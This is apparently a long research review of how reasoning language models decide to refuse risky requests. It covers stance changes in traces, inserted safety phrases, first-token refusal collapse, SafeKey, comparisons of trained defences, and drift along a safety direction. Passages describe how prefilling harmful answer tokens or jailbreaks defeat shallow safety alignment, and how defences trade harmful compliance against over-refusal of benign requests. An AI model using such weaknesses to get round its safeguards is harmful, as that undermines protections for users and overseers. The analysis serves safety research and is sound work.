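A word can be a learned pattern and still affect the reasoning. Ling and colleagues split the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces on AMC23 problems into steps at paragraph breaks. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then classified each step as a statement, a summary, a reflection or a divergence (a switch to another approach). The opening word closely matched the type of step. For example, "Wait" usually opened a reflection and "Then" usually opened a statement.

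This is only a correlation. The model may write "Wait" because it is already about to reflect. DeepSeek-V3's input may also have included the opening word, which could have influenced its output.

Ling and colleagues provide better evidence. They replaced the opening word of every step with a random choice from eight words, including "So", "Wait" and "Alternatively". This lowered average accuracy by 3.0 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4.3 points in the 7-billion-parameter one, so the opening words a model would normally generate help somewhat. But the larger model still solved 88.1% of the GSM8K problems with random opening words, compared with 90.3% normally.

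In the other intervention, a 32-billion-parameter model chose the first token of each step and the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rest. Average accuracy improved by 6.2%, although the larger model supplied only 2.9% of the tokens. Ling and colleagues believe the larger model contributed direction rather than content, since most of its tokens were connectives such as "So" and "Wait". However, the twenty tokens they list account for only 59% of the total, and one of them, "Option", is not a connective. The remaining 41% could include numbers or symbols that revealed part of a solution.

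These experiments make it less useful to ask whether "Wait" is mere wording, because inserting the word into a trace changes how the model reasons afterwards, even though no judgement by the model produced it. Inserting "Avoid" could have the same effect.

### Answering again from the same partial trace

Ri and colleagues studied how much of a trace a model needs before its answer to a risky request settles. They used the same four models and prompts as in their work on first-token probes. For each prompt, they sampled eight traces and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each partial trace, or prefix, they then sampled eight answers and recorded q, the share of answers that were refusals. Continuation variance is the average over the prefixes of

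4q(1 − q)

The factor of 4 makes the maximum equal to 1, which occurs when half of the answers are refusals. If seven of eight answers refuse, q is 0.875 and the value is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.44. If all eight refuse or all eight comply, the value is 0. If a fair coin decided every answer, the average value would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often don't split evenly.

In all four models, continuation variance was below 0.2 after the first 20% of the trace and fell further as the prefix grew. For example, the average would be 0.14 if, out of ten prefixes, eight led to unanimous answers, one to a 7–1 split and one to an even split.

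A coin flip is a lenient baseline for models that rarely refuse. Qwen3-8B refused roughly 9% of all prompts. If it had refused each time with a probability of 9%, whatever the prompt, its continuation variance would have been about 0.30, so a value just below 0.2 would not be very far from chance. For GPT-OSS-20B, which refused about 58%, the same calculation gives 0.85, so a low value is much further from chance.

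Ri and colleagues conclude that the opening of the thinking mostly sets its path and that later thinking rarely changes it. But continuation variance compares only answers from the same prefix, and their description suggests that the model had to answer from the shortened trace without further thinking. If a model refused every time after 20% of its trace and complied every time after all of it, its continuation variance would be zero at both points, even though the rest of the trace had reversed the outcome. Detecting such reversals requires comparing q at different prefix lengths.

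In other experiments, the same team did vary the amount of thinking, sampling 32 answers per prompt with thinking and 32 without. The majority response, whether refusal or compliance, stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or benign. With thinking, GPT-OSS-20B refused more harmful and benign requests, while the other three models complied more with both, so no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones.

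Forcing the models to think beyond their natural stopping point changed little. These results suggest that the reasoning trace affects some outcomes, but mostly by making a model more or less willing to comply in general. It does not reliably help the model distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

The text may also matter even if the outcome is settled early, because the first 20% of a trace may contain several sentences. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the opening sentence often determined the outcome in one of their models. The outcome might therefore be settled before the trace begins, as in explanation (d), or within its first few sentences.

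### Sentences that change sides

A trace can switch from caution to compliance and back while the likely answer stays the same. To find out how often this happens, Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts, half harmful and half benign. Three language models from different companies labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. A stance change is a switch from one leaning to the other.

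For each stance change, the researchers cut the trace at two points: after the last sentence with the old stance and after the last sentence with the new one. They sampled 100 answers at each point and computed

Δ = s × (q_after − q_before)

where q is again the share of refusals, and s is +1 for a change towards refusal and −1 for a change towards compliance. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers refuse after "they never said whose shed it is". After the next sentence, "but hardware shops sell bolt cutters to anyone", only 25 refuse. The trace has turned towards compliance, so Δ = −1 × (0.25 − 0.60) = 0.35. A positive value means that the answers moved in the direction the text suggests.

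Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a stance change. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the answers. Ri and colleagues call changes without a significant effect performative. In 73% to 77% of cases, the outcome was already fixed before the change, meaning at least 95% of the sampled answers agreed. The table shows how the models differ.

| Model | Stance changes per trace | Effective changes per trace | Effective share |
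|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

The models whose traces change sides most often have the smallest share of effective changes, so how often a trace changes sides is a poor guide to how much the model's answer still depends on its reasoning.

However, the share of performative changes is probably somewhat overestimated. With 100 answers at each point, a standard test would detect a shift from an even split only if it were about 14 percentage points or more, so smaller effects count as none. If 98% of the answers already refuse, a further change towards refusal can have almost no measurable effect. The labels are also uncertain, since the three labelling models all agreed on only 64% of sentences in a sample of traces. A mislabelled sentence can create a false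 stance change, which would have no effect on the answers.

When a stance change had an effect, it moved the answers in the direction of the text in 87% to 98% of cases. This finding deserves as much weight as the large share of stance changes that had no effect. A shift that reached significance by chance would match the direction of the text only half the time. Since 2% to 13% of the shifts went against the text, chance can account for at most 4% to 26% of the effective changes. In the rest, the model wrote that it was becoming more or less cautious, and its answers changed accordingly.

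Stance changes may also often alter the answer when the outcome is still open. Only about a quarter of stance changes occurred at that point. If they include most of the changes that altered the answer, then roughly a third of the changes made while the outcome was open altered it in Qwen3-8B, and most did in GPT-OSS-20B. The trace would then influence the answer mainly on prompts where the outcome isn't already settled. This fits the earlier estimate, based on Yamaguchi and colleagues' results, that only a minority of outcomes depend on the trace.

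When changing the stance of the visible reasoning changes the answer, the result doesn't show which feature of the text caused the change. A sentence such as "Wait, this might be illegal" could lower compliance because of the point it makes or because the model has learned to refuse after the word "illegal". To test this, one could rewrite the sentence as "they may not own the shed" and sample 100 answers after each version. If 70 refuse after the original and 68 after the rewrite, the effect comes from the point rather than the safety word. If only 30 refuse after the rewrite, most of the effect comes from the word.

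### Adding safety phrases

Several methods try to make reasoning models safer by putting reminders into their traces. Ri and colleagues tested three of them without retraining the models:

- SafePath starts every trace with "Let's think about safety first."
- SafeRemind adds "Wait, let me think again. Does this request involve potentially harmful content?" It does this up to three times, at points where the model suddenly becomes more certain of its next word.
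- PSR pauses after every 32 tokens and asks the model, in a separate query, whether the text so far is harmful. If the model answers yes, PSR discards the last 32 tokens and samples new ones.

In the version of PSR that the team ran, the question is never added to the trace, so PSR tests the effect of filtering a trace. Only SafePath and SafeRemind test the effect of added words. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered, then the percentage of benign requests it refused, and lower is better for both.

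| Model | Unchanged | SafePath | SafeRemind | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 38.0 / 43.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 32.7 / 70.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 29.8 / 42.7 |

The added phrases reduced harmful compliance and increased the refusal of benign requests in every model. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, five words at the start of the trace cut harmful compliance by more than half and more than doubled the refusal of benign requests.

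Ri and colleagues take this as a sign that the phrases push models towards refusal without making them deliberate better. Phi-4-Reasoning fits this description. With SafePath, it refused 68% of harmful requests and 72% of benign ones, so it no longer refused harmful requests more often. In the other two models, though, refusals of harmful requests rose more than refusals of benign ones, by 40 points compared with 28 in Olmo-3-7B-Think and by 19 compared with 8 in Qwen3-8B. The phrase may have helped these two models recognise some harmful requests, or it may only have made them stricter, since a model that starts out refusing very little can widen the gap between the two refusal rates just by refusing more.

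Ri and colleagues also counted stance changes after adding the phrases. SafePath reduced effective changes per trace by 29% in Qwen3-8B, 41% in GPT-OSS-20B, 64% in Phi-4-Reasoning and 85% in Olmo-3-7B-Think. They interpret this as suppressed deliberation. But a model that is cautious from its first sentence is less likely to change stance later, so it could have evaluated the request just as carefully and reached its decision sooner.

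They don't report results for a neutral phrase of similar length, such as "Let's think about the question first." Without that comparison, the effect of mentioning safety is hard to separate from the effect of any interruption, especially in Phi-4-Reasoning, where three quite different methods had almost the same result. If a neutral phrase also raised refusals to 70%, that would suggest the model reacts to unfamiliar interference with its trace.

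These experiments show that safety words can affect a model's answers when someone else writes them, much as random opening words do on math problems, but they don't show why a model writes such words itself.

### Unsafe traces with safe answers

A model's reasoning trace can be unsafe when its answer is safe, which one would not expect if the trace closely guided the answer. *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested the DeepSeek version of Qwen-7B on harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, with GPT-4o judging the trace and the answer separately. Both were unsafe in 52.1% of responses and both were safe in 21.4%. The trace was unsafe and the answer safe in 25.2%, and the reverse was true in 1.3%. On JBB-Behaviors, another set of harmful requests, 15.0% of responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer.

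Yun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of five human annotators on 100 responses from the DeepSeek version of Llama-8B. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels for 90% of answers and 85% of traces, more than any of the five other evaluators they tested. The annotators agreed only moderately well with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

An error rate of 15% on traces could easily distort these shares. If GPT-4o missed 15% of unsafe traces, about 8% of all responses would appear to have a safe trace and an unsafe answer, even if every unsafe answer followed an unsafe trace. The observed share was 1.3%, so GPT-4o apparently misses few unsafe traces when the answer is also unsafe. Its errors may mostly be safe traces labeled unsafe, in which case the 25.2% figure is too high. This is only a rough check, because the human labels are for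 a different model and different prompts.

A trace can also be unsafe without leaning towards compliance. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked about poisoning someone. The model goes through harmful details in its trace, decides there to refuse, and then refuses in its answer. The trace counts as unsafe because of what it reveals, but its conclusion matches the answer. Many of the mismatches that Yun and colleagues found could be of this kind, and these would not be evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning.

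Li and colleagues tested 15 reasoning models on 41,000 prompts each for both kinds of mismatch. Two language models rated the severity of every trace and answer from 1 to 5 on twenty principles, such as physical harm, privacy and legal compliance. Traces had a higher average severity than answers in all 15 models, but the largest gap, in Gemini-Pro-3.1, was only 0.028 points. Because the scores are averaged over twenty principles, that gap corresponds to about half a point on a single principle per prompt.

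The direction of the gap is consistent, but part of it may arise because traces are often much longer than answers and have more room for something objectionable. The clearest difference was in legal compliance, where traces more often contained illegal or evasive ideas that the answers left out. A word such as "illegal" in these traces might mark where the model detects the problem, or it might appear just before the model generates harmful details.

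A safe trace followed by an unsafe answer would be the most troubling mismatch for the meaning of safety words, but it was rare in the model that Yun and colleagues studied. A trace can also contain many cautious words and still count as unsafe. Yamaguchi and colleagues' altered models, for example, mentioned legal problems and then complied. Some of the 52.1% of responses with an unsafe trace and an unsafe answer may follow the same pattern. Counting the safety words in those traces, and comparing the counts with those from traces that end in refusal, would show how often a model writes "illegal" or "avoid" and then helps anyway.

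## Comparisons of models before and after training

Training changes a model's weights, unlike banning a word, editing a hidden state or resampling a trace. The new weights change the words the model writes, the hidden states behind them, or both. SafeWork-R1's peak words changed with training, but counting words can't show whether the model also represents danger differently. Comparisons of models before and after training can be more informative if they measure more than wording.

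### Early findings on chat models

Researchers first made this comparison in chat models. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) took responses from the chat version of Llama 2 and checked how the untuned base model ranked each token. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens that training had shifted were mostly stylistic, such as discourse markers.

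Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, applied a similar comparison to safety. They fed a chat model and its base model the same harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. At each position, they computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, p and q:

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over the vocabulary. If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the base model reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 1.76. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 in one model and 0.5 each in the other, it is 0.02. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

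The first few tokens of a response can be enough to change whether it is harmful. Making the base version of Llama 2 begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%. Base models have had no safety training, so this is an almost pure case of learned wording, explanation (b). Conversely, starting a chat model's response with several tokens of a harmful answer raised the share of harmful responses from near zero to over 50%.

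However, these comparisons measure next-token probabilities, not hidden states. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. Hidden states at these tokens separated harmful from harmless content better when the tokens were inserted later in the response, and much better than the hidden state at the last ordinary token did. A chat model's hidden states can therefore contain information about harm that barely affects the model's wording.

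Shallowness also depends on the training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment and a decision before responding. This model's divergence from the unaligned model was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision. Reasoning models write a long text before they answer, so earlier findings on chat models don't show where in that text safety training takes effect.

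### Loss of refusal at the first token

*First Token Matters* compares three reasoning models from DeepSeek with instruction-tuned chat models of the same families. To measure refusal inside the models, the researchers first looked for attention heads in the chat model that influence whether a response starts with "I", as in "I'm sorry", or with "Sure". They selected 200 heads, which is about a quarter of all the heads in Qwen2.5-7B. They then switched these heads off on harmful prompts and recorded how the hidden state changed at each layer. The refusal vector v_ℓ points in the opposite direction to the change that layer ℓ contributes. The strength of refusal at position t is the average over all L layers:

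S_t = (1/L) Σ h_ℓ,t · v_ℓ

While the models read a harmful prompt, the reasoning models' scores partly matched the chat models' scores. At the first generated token, the chat models' scores remained high, but the reasoning models' scores dropped sharply. The researchers call this drop "onset refusal collapse".

The size of the effect is the increase in the gap between the two models' scores from the last prompt token to the first generated one, divided by the average absolute score. Suppose the chat model scores 4 at both positions, and the reasoning model falls from 3 to −1. The gap grows from 1 to 5 and the average absolute score is 3, so the result is 4/3, or 133%. Across 100 harmful prompts, the average was 189% for Llama-8B, 100% for Qwen-14B and 20% for Qwen-7B.

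To test whether the drop matters, the researchers changed the start of the trace. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in StrongREJECT that the models then answered.

| Start of the trace | DeepSeek version of Qwen-7B | DeepSeek version of Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.2 | 37.4 |
| "Safety" | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 24.6 | 10.5 |
| Refusal vectors added at the first token | 15.0 | 7.4 |

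The last row is the most informative because the researchers changed the hidden state without supplying a safety word. But they do not report whether the model still began with "Okay". If it began with "I'm sorry" instead, the result would resemble what Qi and colleagues found with base models. They also do not describe any test with a neutral opening word or a random vector.

The measure is probably sensitive to wording. The researchers selected the heads by their effect on "I" versus "Sure", and "Okay" is similar to "Sure". A chat model that has started with "I" and a reasoning model that has started with "Okay" should score differently at that token even if their internal assessment of the request is the same. The score of the DeepSeek version of Llama-8B also dropped noticeably on harmless prompts, where there was nothing to refuse. A simple control would be to make the chat model begin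 with "Okay" and check whether its score falls as far.

Qwen-7B had by far the smallest drop of the three models but answered more harmful requests than Llama-8B, so a bigger drop also doesn't mean a less safe model.

"Loss" may also be the wrong word. The DeepSeek version of Llama-8B comes from the base model, not the instruction-tuned one, so it may never have had the refusal training that it appears to have lost. This comparison has the same limitation as the comparison of model branches in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which warns that differences in training data and objectives prevent it from isolating the effect of reasoning training.

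### How "Okay" rises through the layers

The researchers also used output-head decoding to track the predicted opening word through the network's layers. They split responses to harmful prompts into those that ended in refusal and those that ended in harmful instructions. In both groups, "Okay" and "Alright" rose towards the top of the ranking in the deep layers, while "I" and "Sorry" fell. At layer 32, the last layer, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45.

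The researchers conclude that the deep layers override the safety signal until the reasoning trace is under way. This is plausible for the next word, since "Okay" is the most likely opening whatever the request. But the signal may still be present. The first-token probes of Ri and colleagues predicted the outcome in four other models. Some entries of a hidden state can make "Okay" more likely while others distinguish requests that the model will refuse from those it will answer. And because "Okay" is the most likely opening in both groups, its rise can't explain why the model refuses only one of them. Comparing the refusal score between the two groups would help, but the researchers don't describe such a comparison.

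The researchers also tried to find out which words in the prompt produce "Okay". For the reasoning model, they measured each word's contribution to the score of "Okay" minus that of "Sorry", and for the chat model they measured the reverse. In the reasoning model, instruction words such as "Write" contributed up to about 3.4 times as much as harmful words, compared with about 2 times in the chat model. The researchers interpret this as a focus on the task that leaves less attention for the danger. But a word such as "bomb" would normally raise the score of "Sorry" relative to "Okay" in either model, so it would count positively in the chat model's measure and negatively in the reasoning model's. If the researchers kept the signs, the choice of measures accounts for part of the difference.

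The proposed remedy, SafeToken, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adds one artificial token to the end of the prompt and trains only that token's input vector, which has 4,096 numbers for Llama-8B, on about 1,000 examples. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 37.3% to 2.2%. The same kind of token at the front of the prompt didn't help (41.9%). The unmodified network can evidently produce refusals when something at the right position triggers them. But errors on XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal, rose from 5.2% to 11.6%, and in Qwen-7B from 13.2% to 37.2%, so at least part of the gain comes from refusing more in general.

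### Training for a "safety aha" sentence

*SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) places the decisive moment slightly later. Zhou and colleagues observed that a reasoning model usually restates the request before starting to work on it, and they call the first sentence after the restatement the key sentence. In the padlock trace, it is "Hmm, is that legal?" The response tends to be safe when the key sentence raises a concern, which they call a safety aha moment, and unsafe when it starts on the task. They checked by hand 30 responses from each of two versions of DeepSeek's Llama-8B model, and a key sentence indicated the outcome in 86.7% of responses before safety training and in all of them after it.

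They also suspected that models fail to use their own understanding of a request. They took 148 restatements from successful jailbreaks and asked the same model to judge, from each restatement alone, whether the original request was harmful. It was right in 80.4% of cases, although it had answered all of these requests. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the requests were harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100%.

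SafeKey adds two objectives to ordinary training on safety traces:

- **A safety head.** Two linear classifiers predict whether the request is safe from averaged last-layer hidden states. One uses the prompt and the restatement, and the other only the restatement. The prediction error also changes the model itself, so its hidden states become easier to classify. After training, the researchers discard the classifiers.
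- **Query masking.** The model has to produce the key sentence from the restatement alone, with the prompt hidden.

The full loss is L = L_LM + 0.2 L_head + 0.2 L_mask, where L_LM is the ordinary text-prediction loss. The safety head acts on representations, and the masking acts on how the model gets from one piece of text to the next, so SafeKey offers a rare chance to compare the two. Average harmful response rates across six tests were as follows.

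| DeepSeek model | Ordinary safety training | With masking | With safety head | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6% | 24.8% | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 8B | 23.2% | 22.3% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 14B | 17.6% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 11.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the safety head, which never rewards a particular word. This is evidence against the idea that safety training can only teach phrases. It supports explanation (c), since changing the hidden states before the key sentence also changed what the model did afterward.

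Zhou and colleagues claim that the head makes hidden states encode safety more strongly. They compare its error with that of a second head, which was trained on a frozen model and hardly learned to classify requests at all. Some improvement was guaranteed because they trained the hidden states for this purpose. The second head's failure is also odd, because other researchers' probes easily separate harmful from harmless prompts. It may have had too little training. Zhou and colleagues give examples of the aha moment, but they do not report in their main results how much more often it occurs.

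SafeKey also made models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, the 7B model answered 94.4% of them before safety training, 77.2% after ordinary safety training and 70.4% with SafeKey. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that borderline requests like these are relatively rare in practice.

### Six trained defences compared

Ri and colleagues tested SafeKey and five other training methods on the same four models and difficult prompts as before. STAR-1 trains on 1,000 traces that reason about safety policies. R1-ACT adds a step in which the model assesses harm. ThinkSafe steers the model towards refusal so that it writes its own safety traces, then trains it on them. STAIR and RAPO reward certain kinds of safety reasoning.

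A method that only makes a model stricter will lower harmful compliance and raise over-refusal together. To distinguish this from better judgement, one can calculate a standard measure from signal detection theory from the published rates:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of benign requests refused)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a model only becomes stricter, both terms rise by the same amount and d′ stays the same, assuming its tendency to refuse is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests answered, the percentage of benign requests refused, and d′.

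| Training | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 / 0.43 | 47.3 / 38.5 / 0.36 | 26.5 / 44.9 / 0.76 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 / 0.34 | 35.8 / 45.3 / 0.48 | 71.7 / 14.8 / 0.47 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0 / 0.42 | 52.7 / 33.5 / 0.36 | 71.0 / 19.4 / 0.31 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8 / 0.13 | 53.5 / 39.2 / 0.19 | 54.6 / 46.7 / −0.03 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 / 0.63 | 40.8 / 40.8 / 0.47 | 18.8 / 52.3 / 0.83 |
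| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 / 0.78 | 55.4 / 53.4 / −0.22 | 44.0 / 67.5 / −0.30 |
| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3 / 0.02 | 47.5 / 38.8 / 0.35 | 26.4 / 68.6 / 0.15 |

Ri and colleagues conclude that training mostly moves models along the trade-off between the two errors. For example, SafeKey cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance by 31 points but hardly changed d′, so the model became stricter without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. SafeKey and STAR-1 made GPT-OSS-20B far more compliant. OpenAI had already trained that model to reason about policies, and training on traces from another source may have disrupted what it had learned.

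There are exceptions, though. ThinkSafe raised d′ in all three models, but only slightly in GPT-OSS-20B. RAPO raised it clearly in Qwen3-8B. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO cut harmful compliance from 70.6% to 17.7% while over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.9%, raising d′ from 0.26 to 0.93. These two models seem to have become better at distinguishing harmful requests, although they also refused many more benign ones. RAPO had the opposite effect on the other two models, so it doesn't reliably produce this improvement.

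### What training did to the early signal and the trace

The researchers then repeated two earlier measurements on the trained models, leaving out R1-ACT because it had failed as a defence. After training on external traces (STAR-1 and SafeKey), the AUROC of the first-token probe fell by about 0.11. A fall from 0.95 to 0.84, for example, would mean the probe ranks 16% of pairs wrongly instead of 5%. After training on the model's own traces (ThinkSafe and STAIR), the AUROC stayed about the same.

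Stance changes became rarer after training on either external traces or the model's own traces. After training on external traces, about as many changes shifted the answer as before, so they made up a larger share of the total. After training on the model's own traces, fewer changes shifted the answer.

Ri and colleagues see no consistent gain in deliberation. The results for external traces allow a slightly more hopeful reading, that the outcome is less fixed at the start and depends more on what the model writes. But the probe would also do worse if training had only made the outcomes more erratic. Sampling many traces for each prompt would distinguish these explanations, because erratic outcomes would vary even when the trace stayed the same.

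SafeKey's result is also surprising because its safety head is meant to strengthen the signal before the key sentence. The two findings are compatible if the signal now builds up during the restatement, after the first token. A probe at the end of the restatement could test this.

Stance changes may have fallen partly because traces became shorter. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that STAR-1 training cut the average length of Qwen3-8B's output on graduate-level science questions from 7,554 tokens to 3,449. If traces on risky requests also shrink, the number of changes per trace could fall even if the number per sentence does not.

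*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about current reasoning models, though it doesn't compare these six methods. Most traces stay safe throughout, and those that explore something harmful rarely recover. Safety words in the traces that stay safe would be a formality, whatever the hidden states contain.

### The developers' own figures

A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no reply to Ri and colleagues from the teams behind the tested methods. The nearest substitute is those teams' original results, which look much better than what Ri and colleagues found. *RAPO* reports that its method reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen3-8B from 62.3% to 7.4%, while the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell only from 99.2% to 90.4%.

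Both sets of figures could be correct. The RAPO team counted an attack as successful if a classifier found harmful compliance in the trace or the answer, whereas Ri and colleagues counted any answer that was not a refusal. XSTest is also easier than the benign prompts that Ri and colleagues chose. The RAPO team trained on prompts from WildTeaming, the project that also produced WildJailbreak, so their test was closer to the training data than readers might assume from its name.

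Estimates of over-refusal vary widely, even on a single benchmark. In the tests for *RAPO*, Qwen3-8B with STAR-1 training answered 90.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest. *First Token Matters* reports an error rate of 44.8% for the same model and method on XSTest. The second rate may also include harmful requests that the model answered, but there were probably few of these, since the model answered none of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The training runs or the judges must also have differed. The exact size of the shift towards refusal is therefore uncertain, but Qwen3-8B shifted in that direction in all of these tests.

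### Drift along a safety direction

The comparisons of chat and reasoning models do not show how reasoning training affects a model that already refuses harmful requests. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues measured this directly in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (August 2026). They trained two instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 reasoning traces about mathematics, code and general problems, none of which contained harmful content. After training, the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the larger one.

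The researchers computed a safety direction Ŝ in the same way as a refusal direction, but from 520 harmful prompts, each paired once with a refusal from a template and once with the start of a compliant answer. The drift at layer ℓ is

d_ℓ = (h_trained,ℓ − h_original,ℓ) · Ŝ_ℓ

For example, if Ŝ is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and training moves a hidden state by (−3, −4, 10), the drift is −5. The larger movement in the third entry doesn't affect the drift because Ŝ is 0 there. A negative value means training moved the model away from refusal.

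The researchers measured drift in the layers where hidden states changed most on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. In the 7B model, drift was negative in all of these layers, with a mean of −7.08. In the 3B model, it was positive in some layers and negative in others, with a mean close to zero (−0.013). Since both models became less safe by a similar amount, average drift alone can't explain the decline in safety.

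Across prompts, drift correlated with the increase in harmfulness, at 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that the prompts that moved furthest from safety had the largest increases in harmfulness. But under the definition above, that relationship should produce a negative correlation. They do not explain the discrepancy, though they may have reversed the sign of the drift or used only its size.

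Zhu and colleagues also trained probes on the models before and after reasoning training. A probe for whether a request is harmful remained about 98% accurate, but a probe for whether the model would refuse fell to the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still recognise harm but no longer act on it, which resembles the separation between harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found in chat models. However, the harm probe could rely on alarming vocabulary, which reasoning training would hardly erase. The refusal probe may fail because whether the trained models refuse is now sometimes determined later, while they write. The lower first-token AUROC after training on external traces would fit this explanation too.

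The best evidence that drift matters comes from preventing it. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss, equal to 0.5 times the average squared drift over the chosen layers. With the penalty, the models fulfilled only 10.0% and 11.3% of harmful requests and did slightly worse on science questions. In the 3B model, penalising seven layers nearly eliminated drift in those layers but did not restore safety, because drift persisted in later layers. Safety was restored only when the penalty covered 14 layers.

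The penalty also made the 7B model less likely to write responses with extended thinking, where the harm was concentrated. Its safety may therefore have recovered partly because it went back to answering like a chat model. The researchers do not describe testing a penalty along a random direction, which would show whether any restraint on the hidden states has a similar effect.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their safety direction comes from one fixed refusal template, measured at the last token. All 520 refusals share the same wording, so the direction could represent that sentence, or its style, as well as the decision to refuse. Drift along it might then mean that the model has become less inclined to use a stock apology. Computing the direction from many differently worded refusals, and testing it on others that share none of their phrases, would show how much of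 the drift reflects the decision to refuse.

The effect also did not appear in every model or with every training set. The researchers counted it only when safety fell while reasoning held steady or improved. By that criterion, it did not appear in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, in Gemma 3 4B or in Ministral 3 3B, nor when they trained the 3B model on a different set of mathematics solutions. Some of these cases failed the criterion because reasoning got worse. Gemma's changes in safety were mixed, and Ministral reasoned much worse without becoming more harmful.
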